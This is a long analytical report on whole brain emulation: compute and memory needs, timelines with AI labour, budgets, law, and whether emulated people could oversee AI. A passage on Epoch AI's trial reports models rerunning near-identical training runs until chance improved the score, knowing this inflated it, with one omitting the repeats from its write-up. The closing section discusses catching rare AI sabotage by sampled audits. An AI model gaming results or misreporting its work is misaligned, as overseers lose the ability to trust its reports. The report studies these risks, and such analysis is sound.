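CerebroSim also saves memory in a way that an emulation couldn't. Its connections are random within limits set by brain scans, so the program doesn't have to store them. When a neuron fires, a random number generator recreates the same synapses from the same starting number. In a test on part of the brain, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 22 percent. No short formula can regenerate a particular person's synapses, because they are the product of that person's life. The method also works only if synapses never change, as in CerebroSim and most other brain models.

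Simulations with detailed neurons are far smaller. Feng and colleagues describe a simulation of a mouse's cortex, with nine million neurons and 26 billion synapses, that ran on 145,728 nodes of the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. A human brain has more than 9,000 times as many neurons.

### Faster hardware

The best evidence that special hardware could raise the speed limit comes from small circuits. Schöfmann and colleagues ran a standard test model of one square millimetre of cortex, with 77,000 simple neurons and 300 million synapses, at a record 22.7 times real time. They used four Graphcore IPUs, which are AI chips with 1,472 cores each. Every core has its own small, fast memory beside it, so little time is lost waiting for data. The previous record was about 20 times real time, on custom-configured chips that are harder to reprogram. A single graphics processor has reached 3.7 times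 real time.

A whole brain has about 570,000 times as many synapses as this circuit. At four IPUs per circuit, emulating it would take 2.3 million IPUs, even with simple neurons and no learning. Memory on the chip is fast but small, so this approach raises the speed limit but makes the memory problem much worse. Electricity would be manageable by comparison. At the measured 13 billionths of a joule for each spike delivered to a synapse, a brain whose neurons fired once a second would use about 2.2 megawatts, not counting the power used by the links between chips.

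Neuromorphic computers, whose circuits imitate neurons and do work only when a spike arrives, have a similar difficulty. Intel's Hala Point has 1.15 billion artificial neurons, so 75 such systems would have enough neurons for a human brain. But each has only 128 billion synapses, so supplying 170 trillion would take about 1,300 systems. Such machines also restrict what a model can include. Intel's Loihi chips, for example, limit how precisely synapse strengths can be set and how neurons can behave, which could be a serious problem for a model that has to reproduce a particular person.

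### A compressed model

Modellers could also try to make the emulation smaller. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026), a review, argues that even with more powerful computers, researchers will still need reduced models that don't simulate every spike. It discusses mean-field models, which replace a population of neurons with its average activity. That may be good enough for studying how a drug affects the whole brain, but emulating a person is harder because an average can't preserve a memory that depends on particular synapses.

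A more promising method is distillation, in which engineers train a small neural network to imitate a larger model. The memo cites an estimate by the researcher Joseph Carlsmith that 10¹⁵ operations a second may be enough to match the brain's cognitive work. One H100 can do about that many with its tensor cores, which a distilled network could use. In the best case, the cost of an emulated person might therefore fall from $40,000 an hour to a few dollars.

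djbinder guesses that engineers could distil the next few seconds of a person's behaviour fairly cheaply, but is much less confident about months or years. To learn how someone's beliefs change over a year, the smaller network would need examples, and the full emulation might have to live through that year to provide them. At five times real time, each year of experience would take ten weeks and cost about $70 million. Training would go faster if the brain could be split into regions, with a separate network learning to reproduce the spikes of each.

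A distilled person would be a simulation rather than an emulation, and could go wrong in unfamiliar situations. Operators could keep one full emulation running to check samples of the distilled person's work, but that emulation would still need the full amount of computing.

### How many emulated people could run?

*AI 2027*, a forecast published in 2025, predicted that the world's AI computing would equal 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. At 20,000 H100s per emulated person, that could run 2,000 people. One percent of it could run 20, or between 10 and 40 across the memo's range, and a hundred emulated people would need 5 percent.

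In the same forecast, the stock of chips grows to 100 million by the end of 2027, when one percent of it could run 50 emulated people instead of 20. But the forecast measures chips by their arithmetic performance, and the number of emulated people depends on memory, which has improved much more slowly. From Japan's Earth Simulator in 2004 to El Capitan two decades later, the processing power of leading supercomputers grew about 42,000-fold and their memory only 540-fold. If that pattern continues, the cost of running an emulated person will fall more slowly than the cost of arithmetic.

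## How far could powerful AI labour shorten the work?

AI that could do most of expert researchers' thinking might plausibly cut the development of human emulation from decades to a few years. A few months is probably out of reach, because neurons take time to grow, tissue to prepare and animals to learn. The 2026 memo puts the minimum at about a year after AI reaches human level. Allowing for failed tests, a trial on a primate and some testing of the emulated person raises this to two to four years. In late 2026, AI is very good at engineering and at problems with checkable answers, but it is still weak at open-ended research and has helped scientists less with laboratory work than with desk work.

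### The forecasts and their conditions

Schons gives an optimistic date of the late 2040s for the first human emulation. This assumes that researchers first emulate an animal with fewer than a million neurons and then produce a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s. Schons adds that the human emulation could easily take 20 to 50 years longer, extending the forecast to the end of the century. The Allen Institute's estimate of a few decades falls within this range, but it comes from an article about the report that Schons led, so it adds little independent support.

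An older forecast, *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014), simulated 100,000 random scenarios. In each one, emulation arrives when a project can afford enough computing power, scan a whole brain and turn the scan into a working model. Half of the successful scenarios reached emulation by 2064, and only 2.4 percent did so before 2040. With different data on computer prices, the median was 2059 and the chance of success before 2040 was 10 percent. Sandberg warns that the results mostly reflect the guesses that went into the model.

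Computing power was the last requirement to arrive in 56 percent of Sandberg's scenarios, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent. The scenarios now look too pessimistic about computing. Sandberg allowed a project up to $1 billion for computers, and by the estimates in the previous section, a supercomputer costing about $600 million could already just about run one emulated person. Scenarios in which neuroscience or scanning arrived last tended to finish earlier than those in which computing power did.

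Two forecasts are much earlier. Dalrymple thought in 2023 that uploads might be possible before 2040 with unlimited funding, and *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* describes the plan as taking 15 years and about $500 billion, which would mean 2038. The memo's estimate for the first emulated person is a year after human-level AI arrives, which the memo puts within 20 years and probably within five to ten. The five-to-ten-year range would mean an emulated person in roughly 2032 to 2037.

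The memo also broadly accepts Schons's dates for a world in which human-level AI doesn't come first. The memo's two forecasts are therefore at least ten years apart and differ only in what they assume AI can do. Schons expects AI to speed up some steps enormously but doubts that the gains will multiply across dozens of interdependent steps, many of them physical.

The forecasts are also for different achievements. Schons expects the first human emulation to be generic, because modellers will have to combine data from many individuals, and regards copying a particular person's memories and personality as a further, more speculative step. The memo's year is meant to produce an emulation of a particular person who can learn, which is what oversight requires. Its forecast sets an earlier date for a harder achievement, so it depends very heavily on the AI.

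### Which tasks AI can speed up

In the 2023 dialogue, Dalrymple ranked the tasks by how soon AI could speed them up. Tracing neurons ranked first because deep learning had been doing it since 2017. PATHFINDER's later 84-fold gain in proofreading supports the ranking.

Dalrymple listed modelling next. AI systems can write thousands of candidate models, fit them to recordings and discard the bad ones, although a shortage of recordings would limit what they learned. The next item was smarter imaging, in which software points the beam at the most informative parts of the tissue and so uses fewer electrons or photons. This would save microscope time as well as researchers' time. Dalrymple then listed the design of microscopes and of machines that prepare and slice tissue.

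Dalrymple put manufacturing last. It involves planning production, cutting costs, and handling breakdowns and replacement parts for a huge number of microscopes. Dalrymple thought automating all this would require something close to a superintelligence that could maintain a fleet of robots without human help.

Some of the work has to wait for chemical and biological processes. By the memo's estimate, preparing a one-millimetre block of brain for expansion microscopy takes four to five days, most of which is waiting for chemicals to soak in and gels to set. Preparing a whole brain would take at least several weeks, however many machines worked on it. Cultured neurons take one to three months to mature. AI might find faster methods for either, but it would have to test each one on real cells or tissue and wait for the result. Animal tests are also slow. To check whether an emulated mouse remembers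 a maze for as long as a real one does, researchers have to wait for the real mouse to forget it.

Trial and error can take longer than any single wait. According to Schons, the team that recorded and scanned the brain of one larval zebrafish needed hundreds of attempts to get a usable pair of datasets. That project began in 2019, and a fish's brain is far smaller than a mouse's. Schons adds that much of the skill is tacit and built up over years in the lab, so an AI system can't get it simply by reading published papers.

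The task that AI's effect is hardest to judge for is working out what a failed emulation is missing. In the dialogue, Sandberg gave the example of a researcher who runs an experiment, scans the tissue and simulates it, then finds that the simulation disagrees with the experiment. The fault could be in the simulator, the scan or the experimental data, and AI assistants could check all three at once. If they find nothing, the model may lack some biological process that nobody has thought of. Choosing which process to look for, and inventing a way to scan for it, takes a deep understanding of the field. Another participant replied that automating everything else would still help, since researchers who now face this question a few times a week could face it a few times a day. That is true when each test takes hours, but much less so when each test needs a new batch of neurons.

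### How much a tenfold gain is worth

Suppose a programme would take 20 years without powerful AI labour, with 12 years of thinking and 8 years of physical work done one after the other. If AI makes the thinking ten times faster, it takes 1.2 years and the whole programme takes 9.2 years, which is only about 2.2 times faster. Making the thinking a hundred times faster instead of ten would save only about one more year.

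Extra equipment can shorten the physical part. Suppose 6 of the 8 years are spent on imaging and other work that a project can divide among more machines, and the other 2 are spent waiting for neurons, chemistry and animals.

| Speed of thinking | Equipment | Thinking | Divisible physical work | Waits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 12 years | 6 years | 2 years | 20 years |
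| 10 times | Ordinary | 1.2 years | 6 years | 2 years | 9.2 years |
| 100 times | Ordinary | 0.1 years | 6 years | 2 years | 8.1 years |
| 10 times | 4 times as much | 1.2 years | 1.5 years | 2 years | 4.7 years |
| 10 times | 10 times as much | 1.2 years | 0.6 years | 2 years | 3.8 years |

In the last row, the waits take up more than half the time. AI could still reduce them by choosing better experiments, so that the project needs fewer rounds. If it halved the number of rounds, the physical work and the waits would both halve, and the total would fall from 3.8 to 2.5 years. Accurate simulations of synapses could replace some rounds.

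These numbers are only illustrative, and nobody has a reliable figure for how the work in a real programme would divide. People who agree about the biology can still disagree about dates because they assume different laboratories and funding. Someone who assumes better AI in today's laboratories will expect something like the second row, while someone who assumes better AI with enormous funding will expect something like the last.

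### The shortest path to an emulated person

The memo bases its minimum time on the physical steps that must happen in sequence. The functional model takes 3 to 12 months. The low end assumes two batches of neurons, one to derive the rules and one to check them, and relies mostly on simulations. The high end assumes three or four batches. Scanning a mouse, emulating it and comparing the emulation's behaviour with the mouse's then takes 2 to 4 months. The human scan takes another 2 to 4 months.

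These ranges add up to between 7 and 20 months, close to the memo's summary of about 6 months at best and more realistically over a year. But a first attempt at emulating any mammal will probably fail, so the table below adds two failed mouse rounds, each followed by a repeat as long as the original test. It also adds a primate stage, because the memo mentions monkeys as a possible precaution but gives no time for them. The 3 to 6 months for this stage is a guess, longer than for a mouse because the brain is larger and there is more behaviour to check.

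| Stage | Memo | With failures and a primate |
|---|---|---|
| Functional model | 3–12 months | 3–12 months |
| First mouse test | 2–4 months | 2–4 months |
| Two repeats | – | 4–8 months |
| Primate test | – | 3–6 months |
| Human scan | 2–4 months | 2–4 months |
| Total | 7–20 months | 14–34 months |

If both mouse failures came from wrong rules for how synapses change, each would also require a new batch of neurons. That would add 2 to 6 months and bring the total to 16 to 40 months.

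Even this assumes that the microscopes are ready when the scan begins. Imaging a human brain in three months instead of a year requires four times as many microscopes: 64,000 by the memo's estimate, or about 264,000 at the slower imaging speed that Collins and colleagues report. Manufacturers now make a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year. Under the memo's plan, factories would build them while researchers work on the functional model. But the project would then have to choose a design before the mouse tests have shown what the scan needs to capture. If it planned for five protein labels and the tests showed that it needed twenty, three months of imaging would become a year.

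After the human scan, somebody still has to test the emulated person. If the emulation runs at twice the speed of a biological brain, observing one year of that person's life would take six months. Adding this to the 14 to 34 months gives a total of 20 to 40 months, and new batches of neurons could extend that to nearly four years.

The memo's timeline starts when human-level AI arrives, but its reasoning assumes superintelligent AI that makes proofreading essentially free and designs experiments far better than people can. AI that only matched experts would probably make more mistakes and need more rounds of experiments. The memo also has no separate stage for the small animal that Schons puts before the mouse. Researchers could emulate one while neurons were growing for the mouse model, but if they failed, they would have to delay the mouse emulation.

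### What AI could do in late 2026

Researchers at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measure progress by time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model can complete in half of its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a harder set of tasks, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. If that rate continued, the horizon would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in about 22 months, or around September 2028.

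The trend seems solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at the current rate of growth that would shift the 2028 date by only about four months.

It is much less clear how well the trend predicts real research, because most of METR's tasks involve software and many have answers that a computer can check. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on how AI performs real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. If the gap stayed at 33-fold, performance on real work would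 trail the trend by about 18 months, but Naam argues that the gap is growing.

In METR's own tests, models also did worse on tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Deciding what a failed brain emulation is missing is much more like these tasks than like writing software.

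*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether AI could invent something comparable to a recent human discovery. Epoch gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of processor time to develop a new way of training language models. It compared the results with a method that human researchers had published too recently for either model to have seen. Sol's method achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain after adjusting for the extra time it took to run, and Fable 5's achieved no real improvement. Two newer models had probably seen the human method in training but still did not fully match it, so the models had difficulty implementing ideas as well as inventing them.

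How the models reported their results is more worrying for emulation. Both repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate the result. Sol's write-up did not mention the repeats. Sandberg feared that modellers would make a wrong brain model fit the data, and an AI system that behaved like this could do so faster than people could check. In most fields a later experiment would expose the mistake, but in emulation that experiment might be the destructive scan of a person.

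*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes a similar test from July 2026. AI agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. These tests cover only a few projects, and models are improving quickly, so they are better evidence of what AI agents can do in 2026 than of what they will be able to do in 2028.

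Measured gains in speed are still far below tenfold. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a trial in which people using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast. The trial compared two AI models on one programming task, so the gain over working without AI could be larger. Newsroom America also mentions a METR study which found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. In the 20-year example, doubling the speed of thinking would shorten the work to 14 years.

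Scientists in general report smaller gains. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. In a forty-hour week, that would let them do about 1.2 times as much, which would shorten the 20-year programme to 18 years. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, as one would expect if AI sped up the generation of hypotheses more than the experiments to test them. These are all the scientists' own estimates.

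Other evidence supports this. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI is helping less in the laboratory. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million messages that academic scientists sent to ChatGPT and found that reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's use. Almost all the scientists who answered their survey expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, most often because it would help them finish tasks faster.

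Automated laboratories could clear part of the backlog. By the memo's estimate, one system of incubators and liquid-handling robots could look after about 38,000 wells of cultured neurons at a time, or roughly 200,000 a year if each batch took two months. AI could run many such systems day and night, choose what to test in each well and analyse the results within hours. But it would then have to wait another two months for new neurons to mature before it could test the next idea on them.

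## What would a rapid programme cost, and what would governments have to mobilise?

A five-year programme to emulate one person would cost between $6 billion and $143 billion. The high figure assumes existing microscopes, while the low one depends on a microscope that nobody has built. Governments have paid for projects of this size before, but trained people and equipment would be hard to find. Fewer than 500 people work on brain emulation, and even the lowest-cost programme would need about fifty times as many research microscopes as manufacturers now make in a year.

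### A rough budget

The budget below assumes that powerful AI does much of the research and that the human scan takes one year. It draws on the estimates in earlier sections.

| Item | Low | High | What the two figures assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, fish and fly | $0.1 billion | $0.5 billion | One small animal, or several |
| Mouse | $1 billion | $10 billion | Schons's estimate, or ten times as much |
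| Marmoset monkey | $0.1 billion | $1 billion | New or existing microscopes |
| Functional model | $0.1 billion | $10 billion | A million measurements of cultured neurons, or 100 million |
| Microscopes for the human scan | $2.8 billion | $65 billion | New or existing microscopes |
| Tissue laboratories | $1 billion | $10 billion | Thick blocks of brain, or thin slices |
| Tracing and proofreading | $0.1 billion | $36 billion | Nearly full automation, or the speed of PATHFINDER |
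| Data storage | $0.2 billion | $7 billion | Heavily compressed images, or raw images with backups |
| Computers for the emulated person | $0.6 billion | $3.5 billion | One supercomputer, or five full-size copies for a year |
| **Total** | **$6 billion** | **$143 billion** | |

The programme would scan a marmoset's brain as a rehearsal for scanning a human one. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of the marmoset's brain would fill 11.6 exabytes, which implies a volume of about six cubic centimetres. That is 12 times the volume of a mouse's brain but only about a two-hundredth of a human's, so scanning it would add little to the total cost. A macaque's brain is 18 times larger than a marmoset's and would be a much more expensive test.

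The cost of the tissue laboratories depends on how thick the pieces of brain they process can be. The 2026 memo assumes 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre, each needing 1.5 to 2.5 hours of hands-on work, or 900 to 1,500 full-time workers for a year. But laboratories usually expand slices only 50 micrometres thick. Cutting every block into 20 such slices would take 20 times as many workers, or 18,000 to 30,000, unless robots did the work or each slice covered a wider area. The table uses costs of $150,000 a year per worker and $500 to $5,000 per cubic millimetre for chemicals. The chemical prices are guesses because the memo doesn't include any.

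*Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* estimates that a scan with larger voxels than the one described earlier would produce 206 exabytes of raw images. The disks to store them would cost $2.3 billion, or about $7 billion with two backup copies. The computing needed to trace the neurons would cost far less. The memo's estimate is up to $5 million, although its own figures for the slowest method imply about $56 million.

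The table leaves out the cost of AI labour, a reserve for overruns and the cost of extra protein labels. Nobody can price the AI labour without knowing how much the programme would use. Labelling twenty proteins and still finishing the scan within a year would raise the low total to about $14 billion and the high total to $338 billion. Letting the scan take two years would halve the number of microscopes needed, but leave less time to test the emulated person.

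### How published estimates compare

| Source | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Zanichelli and colleagues | $10 billion or more | An international effort to emulate a human brain |
| The 2026 memo | About $10 billion | Equipment for the fastest possible human scan |
| Schons | Tens of billions | The first human emulation, by the late 2040s |
| Schons | About $100 billion | The first human connectome |
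| Dalrymple's 2023 plan | About $500 billion | Fifteen years of work on uploading |

Schons appears to give a higher cost for a connectome than for an emulation, which would have to include one. This is probably because the $100 billion for a connectome assumes current prices for microscopes and storage, while the emulation estimate is for the 2040s, when both should be cheaper. A rapid programme would have to buy its equipment within a few years, so $100 billion is the better comparison, although a very large order would lower the price of each microscope. Schons also warns that costs could easily be ten times higher, which would put the first human emulation in the hundreds of billions.

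Most of the disagreement is about the cost of mapping each neuron. The first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron, and recent maps of small animals have cost about $100. A chart in the summary by Zanichelli and colleagues projects a fall to about $1 by 2030, at which price a human connectome would cost $86 billion. Mapping a human brain for $1 billion would require a cost of about one cent per neuron, but Schons estimates that proofreading alone costs about $1,000 for a rodent neuron. PATHFINDER's 84-fold improvement would reduce that to about $12 if it applied in full.

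The memo's estimate is lower mainly because it assumes hypothetical microscopes, and it covers only the scanning equipment. Dalrymple's plan would run three times as long as the programme budgeted here and predates PATHFINDER, so its $500 billion figure is not directly comparable.

Zanichelli and colleagues released an online cost calculator alongside their report. The user chooses an animal and an imaging method, and the calculator breaks down the cost. Its formulas and inputs are public, so readers who distrust these totals can change a microscope's speed or price and see how much the result changes. This is more useful than a single total because assumptions about microscopes and proofreading account for most of the range in the estimates.

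### What governments and funders spend now

A programme costing about $30 billion would be five times the budget's low figure and a fifth of its high one. Spread over five years, it would cost $6 billion a year. The memo estimates that projects aimed specifically at emulation receive only the low tens of millions of dollars a year, so the programme would multiply their funding by at least 200.

Estimates of total neuroscience spending vary with what they include. In their summary, Zanichelli and colleagues give about $0.5 billion a year for basic neuroscience worldwide, averaged over 20 years. This looks too low, because the NIH BRAIN Initiative in the United States alone had $680 million in 2023. The memo gives $1 billion to $2 billion a year for the parts of basic neuroscience most relevant to computation, but elsewhere gives $2 billion to $4 billion. It puts all neuroscience at about $30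 billion a year, most of it on disease. A $6 billion programme would be larger than the field it drew on by any of these counts except the last.

The programme's cost would still be small compared with spending on AI. The memo puts AI research and development at $100 billion to $200 billion a year, so the programme would cost 3 to 6 percent as much. Data centres add a great deal more to AI spending. Governments that treated emulation as part of their response to AI could probably find the money, but no government has such a plan.

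The closest thing to a national programme is the NIH BRAIN Initiative, but emulation is not among its goals. Its *Inventing the Future* (2025) sets out four areas of work for the next ten years: a shared system for brain data, treatments that target particular circuits, research on the human brain, and exchanges of ideas between neuroscience and AI. The initiative's budget has fallen by more than half, from $680 million in 2023 to $402 million in 2024 and $321 million in 2025.

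A compressed human scan would be about 1,600 times larger than the nearly 12 petabytes that the NIH BRAIN Initiative holds in nine archives. The initiative also worries that short grants leave the long-term upkeep of its archives uncertain. That uncertainty would be a much more serious problem for a project whose archive held the only copy of a person.

Its programme for mapping connections is more directly useful. According to Schons, it aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete mouse wiring diagram by 2033. A five-year programme would have to move faster than that almost from the start. E11 Bio's barcodes, Google Research's proofreading software and the recordings from Stanford's "digital twin" initiative could also help an emulation programme, but no organisation is responsible for combining them.

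### Finding the people

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 5,000 people work on emulation or in closely related parts of neuroscience, hardware and software. If the programme began with all 500 specialists and doubled its staff every year, it would have 16,000 people after five years, and half its staff at any time would have less than a year's experience.

This matters less for routine work. A technician can learn to mount blocks of gel without understanding the whole project, and the memo estimates that assembling 16,000 microscopes would take only about 500 people a year. The programme would be short of people who can tell why a gel tore, why the software lost an axon, or why an emulated mouse stopped learning. Powerful AI could take over much of the analysis, but experienced people would have to show it the laboratory skills that nobody has written down.

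Existing institutions would also have to change. University laboratories are badly suited to running one production line for years because they depend on small grants and on students who need papers of their own. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend start-ups and focused research organisations, which are non-profits set up to build one tool or dataset and then close. They expect even a mouse connectome to require a central facility, and acknowledge that this could leave fewer groups able to contribute.

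Early funding would do the most good if it paid for training and several competing pilot projects. A government that tried to spend $6 billion in the first year would mostly bid up the salaries of the same few hundred people, or buy microscopes before anyone knew what they needed to detect.

### Factories, chips and donors

Microscopes are the largest manufacturing problem. The parts for 16,000 fast light microscopes would cost an estimated $0.8 billion to $1.6 billion. Assembly is fairly simple, but suppliers would have to make many more scientific cameras, lasers and precision stages (which move the sample under the lens). Electron microscopes would be even harder to produce. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that scanning a human brain in a decade would take 30,000 of them, which would cost $15 billion to $300 billion at the prices they give. They compare the buildings needed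 to house these microscopes to modern semiconductor plants.

About 3,300 one-millimetre blocks would have to enter the tissue laboratories every day. Each takes four to five days to prepare, so between 13,000 and 16,000 would be in preparation at once. Every block would need a label and a recorded position, because a mix-up would connect the wrong parts of the brain.

Even after compression, the microscopes would produce about 50 petabytes a day, a tenth of what TikTok's owner, ByteDance, processes. The programme would need to compress the images beside the microscopes, as particle physicists filter data beside their detectors, and put the data centre on the same site.

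Chips and electricity look easier to obtain. Running one emulated person on 20,000 H100s would take roughly 28 megawatts if each chip and its share of the cooling used 1.4 kilowatts. The microscopes would use about 32 megawatts at two kilowatts each. Five unpruned copies would need 200,000 chips and 280 megawatts, the scale of a large but no longer unusual data centre.

The programme would also need breeding colonies, surgical theatres and behavioural laboratories for mice and monkeys. Above all, it would need human donors. Technicians would have to practise on brains that people had agreed to donate for research, at least some of them in nearly perfect condition. Ordinary brain banks often receive tissue hours after death, when it has begun to decay. The final donor would have to be someone whose judgement others trusted, who understood that the scan might fail, and who was willing to let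 other people copy and run the emulation.

### Legal powers and limits

In the United States, the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government require companies to fill its orders before those of other customers. The government can also pay companies to expand production. Officials could use these powers to obtain cameras, lasers and chips, but they would first have to argue that emulation served national defence. Most of the act expires unless Congress renews it every few years.

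Donation law covers the brains used for practice fairly well. American states have versions of the Uniform Anatomical Gift Act, which lets adults leave their bodies to research. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, the Human Tissue Act 2004 requires consent and a licence. Neither law was written for the possibility that donated tissue might become a thinking person. American research ethics rules define a human subject as a living individual, so they mostly exclude dead donors, and it is unclear whether they would cover an emulated person.

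The timing of death is a harder problem. Preservation works best when the heart is still pumping or has just stopped, and the mouse experiments started with anaesthetised animals. Preserving a living person's brain this way would kill them, which most countries would treat as homicide even if the person consented. Assisted dying laws permit particular methods for particular patients, and do not cover pumping fixative through a healthy volunteer. Without a new law, a team would have to wait beside a dying donor and begin within minutes of death, much as transplant teams do, and illness might already have damaged the brain by then.

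Barcoding would face additional rules because it requires gene therapy before death. In the United States, researchers would need permission from the Food and Drug Administration to test it. Patients would take the risk of treatment for no medical benefit.

Countries might also compete by relaxing their rules. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Neuroscience* (2026) describes American leadership as essential to global norms on neuroscience ethics and research with human subjects. A government in a hurry would be poorly placed to provide it. If governments agreed on standards for donors and emulated people before the mouse stage, they would be under less pressure to improvise them later.

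### Lessons from five large projects

The costs below are approximate, and the conversions to 2026 dollars use consumer prices.

| Project | Cost in 2026 dollars | Duration | Basic science at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | $35 billion | About 3 years to the first bomb | Fission known, chain reaction not yet achieved |
| Apollo | $260 billion | 8 years to the first landing | Physics known, much of the engineering untested |
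| Human Genome Project | $6.5 billion | 13 years | Genetic code and sequencing known |
| Operation Warp Speed | $23 billion | 7 months to the first authorised vaccine | Vaccine methods and viral target known |
| EU Human Brain Project | $0.9 billion | 10 years | Rules for simulating a brain largely unknown |

An emulation programme could easily cost as much as the Manhattan Project, but it would have less scientific theory to guide it. Fission was discovered in 1938, and physicists soon understood why a bomb might work. They still had a serious surprise in 1944, when they found that plutonium made in reactors would not work in the simple design they had planned, and they reorganised their laboratory around another. They could recover quickly because they understood the physics well enough to work out what had gone wrong, whereas neuroscientists have no comparable theory of plasticity.

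The Human Genome Project is a better guide to scanning. Its scientists knew what they wanted to read and had a slow, expensive way to read it. They spent much of the early effort mapping the genome, making sequencing cheaper and sequencing smaller genomes, including those of yeast and a roundworm, before producing most of the human sequence near the end. A connectome project could proceed in the same way, since researchers already know how to trace neurons and mostly need to do it faster.

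The Human Brain Project offers a warning about the functional model. Its founder, Henry Markram, said in 2009 that a human brain could be simulated within ten years. In 2014, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the project's narrow focus and management, and the EU later changed both. The project left brain atlases, software and a shared research infrastructure, but no emulation of a human brain. Its budget was modest, but a larger one could not have bought the missing rules for how synapses change in 2013, and money still cannot buy them.

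Under Operation Warp Speed, the American government saved time by backing several vaccines and paying companies to manufacture doses before trials had finished, knowing that it might have to throw some away. An emulation programme could similarly support two kinds of microscope and prepare factories for both. However, vaccine developers had a clear test of success within months, whereas a convincing test of an emulated mouse's long-term memory would take about as long as the memory is supposed to last.

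### Paying in stages

Most of the budget goes on the human scan, so a funder can learn a great deal before committing that money. The stages below divide up the same budget.

| Stage | Cost | Test before the next payment |
|---|---|---|
| Methods and the worm | $10–50 million | Recover the wiring and behaviour of artificial brains, then predict how a living worm responds when neurons are switched on or off |
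| Fly and zebrafish | $90–450 million | Match withheld recordings, and learn and forget at the same rate as the real animal |
| Mouse and functional model | $1.1–20 billion | Show what the scanned mouse had learned, then form new memories that last for weeks |
| Marmoset and pilot plant | $0.2–4 billion | Preserve one monkey's learned habits, and run the scanning line for a month within a set error rate |
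| Human scan and testing | $4.6–118 billion | Recover known memories and pass months of tests before receiving any authority |

The first stage can begin cheaply with the artificial brains from Carboncopies, whose competition is modelled on ImageNet, the image-recognition contest that helped drive progress in AI. A team that can't reconstruct an artificial brain is not ready for a real one. The next step is living worms, the starting point that The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* argues for. Even a worm model would need several kinds of experiment on the same animal, repeated in many animals.

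An independent group should choose the tests in advance and hide the answers from both the modellers and their AI systems. This is especially important in a programme run largely by AI, because the AI models in Epoch AI's trial inflated their scores.

The pilot plant would have about 5 percent of the microscopes needed for the human scan. It could image a marmoset brain in around five weeks, then spend a month imaging five cubic centimetres of donated human brain, nearly 5,000 times the volume of the largest piece mapped so far. This work would expose problems with cutting, staining and data handling before the human scan began. By the end of this stage, the funder would have spent between $1.4 billion and $25 billion, leaving more than three-quarters of the budget for the human scan.

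The timing of the stages is much less certain than their order. At the ordinary pace of research, the second stage alone could take all five years, judging by estimates the Allen Institute reports. With powerful AI labour, the first two stages might take a year, the mouse and marmoset two more, and the human scan and its tests the remaining two.

Even that would be impossible if a government waited for every test before ordering any equipment. It could avoid most of the delay by paying suppliers to design production lines and reserve capacity during the mouse stage, with the right to cancel. It would place the full order for microscopes only after the marmoset test had shown what resolution they need and how many proteins must be labelled.

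## Would emulated people be good overseers of AI?

Emulated people probably wouldn't be a good choice for most oversight work. One emulated person could read less than a thousandth of what AI models would write on the hardware used to run that person, and biological people with AI tools could do most of the job for a fortieth of the price or less. Emulated people would have an advantage when a decision needs human judgement, can't wait for a biological person to think it over, and comes up rarely enough for a few minds to handle. Even then, some of the measures that would keep them trustworthy would seriously wrong them if they were conscious.

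### What one person could check

By the central estimate in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, the 20,000 H100s that run one emulated person could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. If each copy writes 2,000 words a minute, together they write 2.5 to 5 million. A person reads about 250 words a minute, so an emulated person could read 0.005 to 0.01 percent of the output at ordinary human speed, or 0.025 to 0.05 percent at five times that speed. If future models need 100 chips each, only 200 copies would fit, and the share would rise to 0.06 percent at ordinary speed and 0.3 percent at five times that speed. But one copy can usually write for many users at once, so the true share could be much lower.

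An emulated person could oversee AI by approving major decisions rather than reading everything. If they were awake for two-thirds of the time and spent half an hour on each decision, they could make 32 decisions a day at ordinary speed, or 160 at five times that speed. Each AI copy could then have one decision reviewed every 8 to 78 days. That is enough if AI systems need approval only for rare and serious steps, such as releasing a new model, but far too little for routine work.

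Auditing samples works well for common faults. If 1 percent of the AI's work is faulty, 300 random samples have a 95 percent chance of including at least one faulty piece, however much work the AI does. An emulated person could review 300 samples in two to nine days. But if an AI system sabotages one piece in 100,000, one emulated person would have to review about 300,000 samples for the same chance of catching it, which would take between 5 and 26 years.

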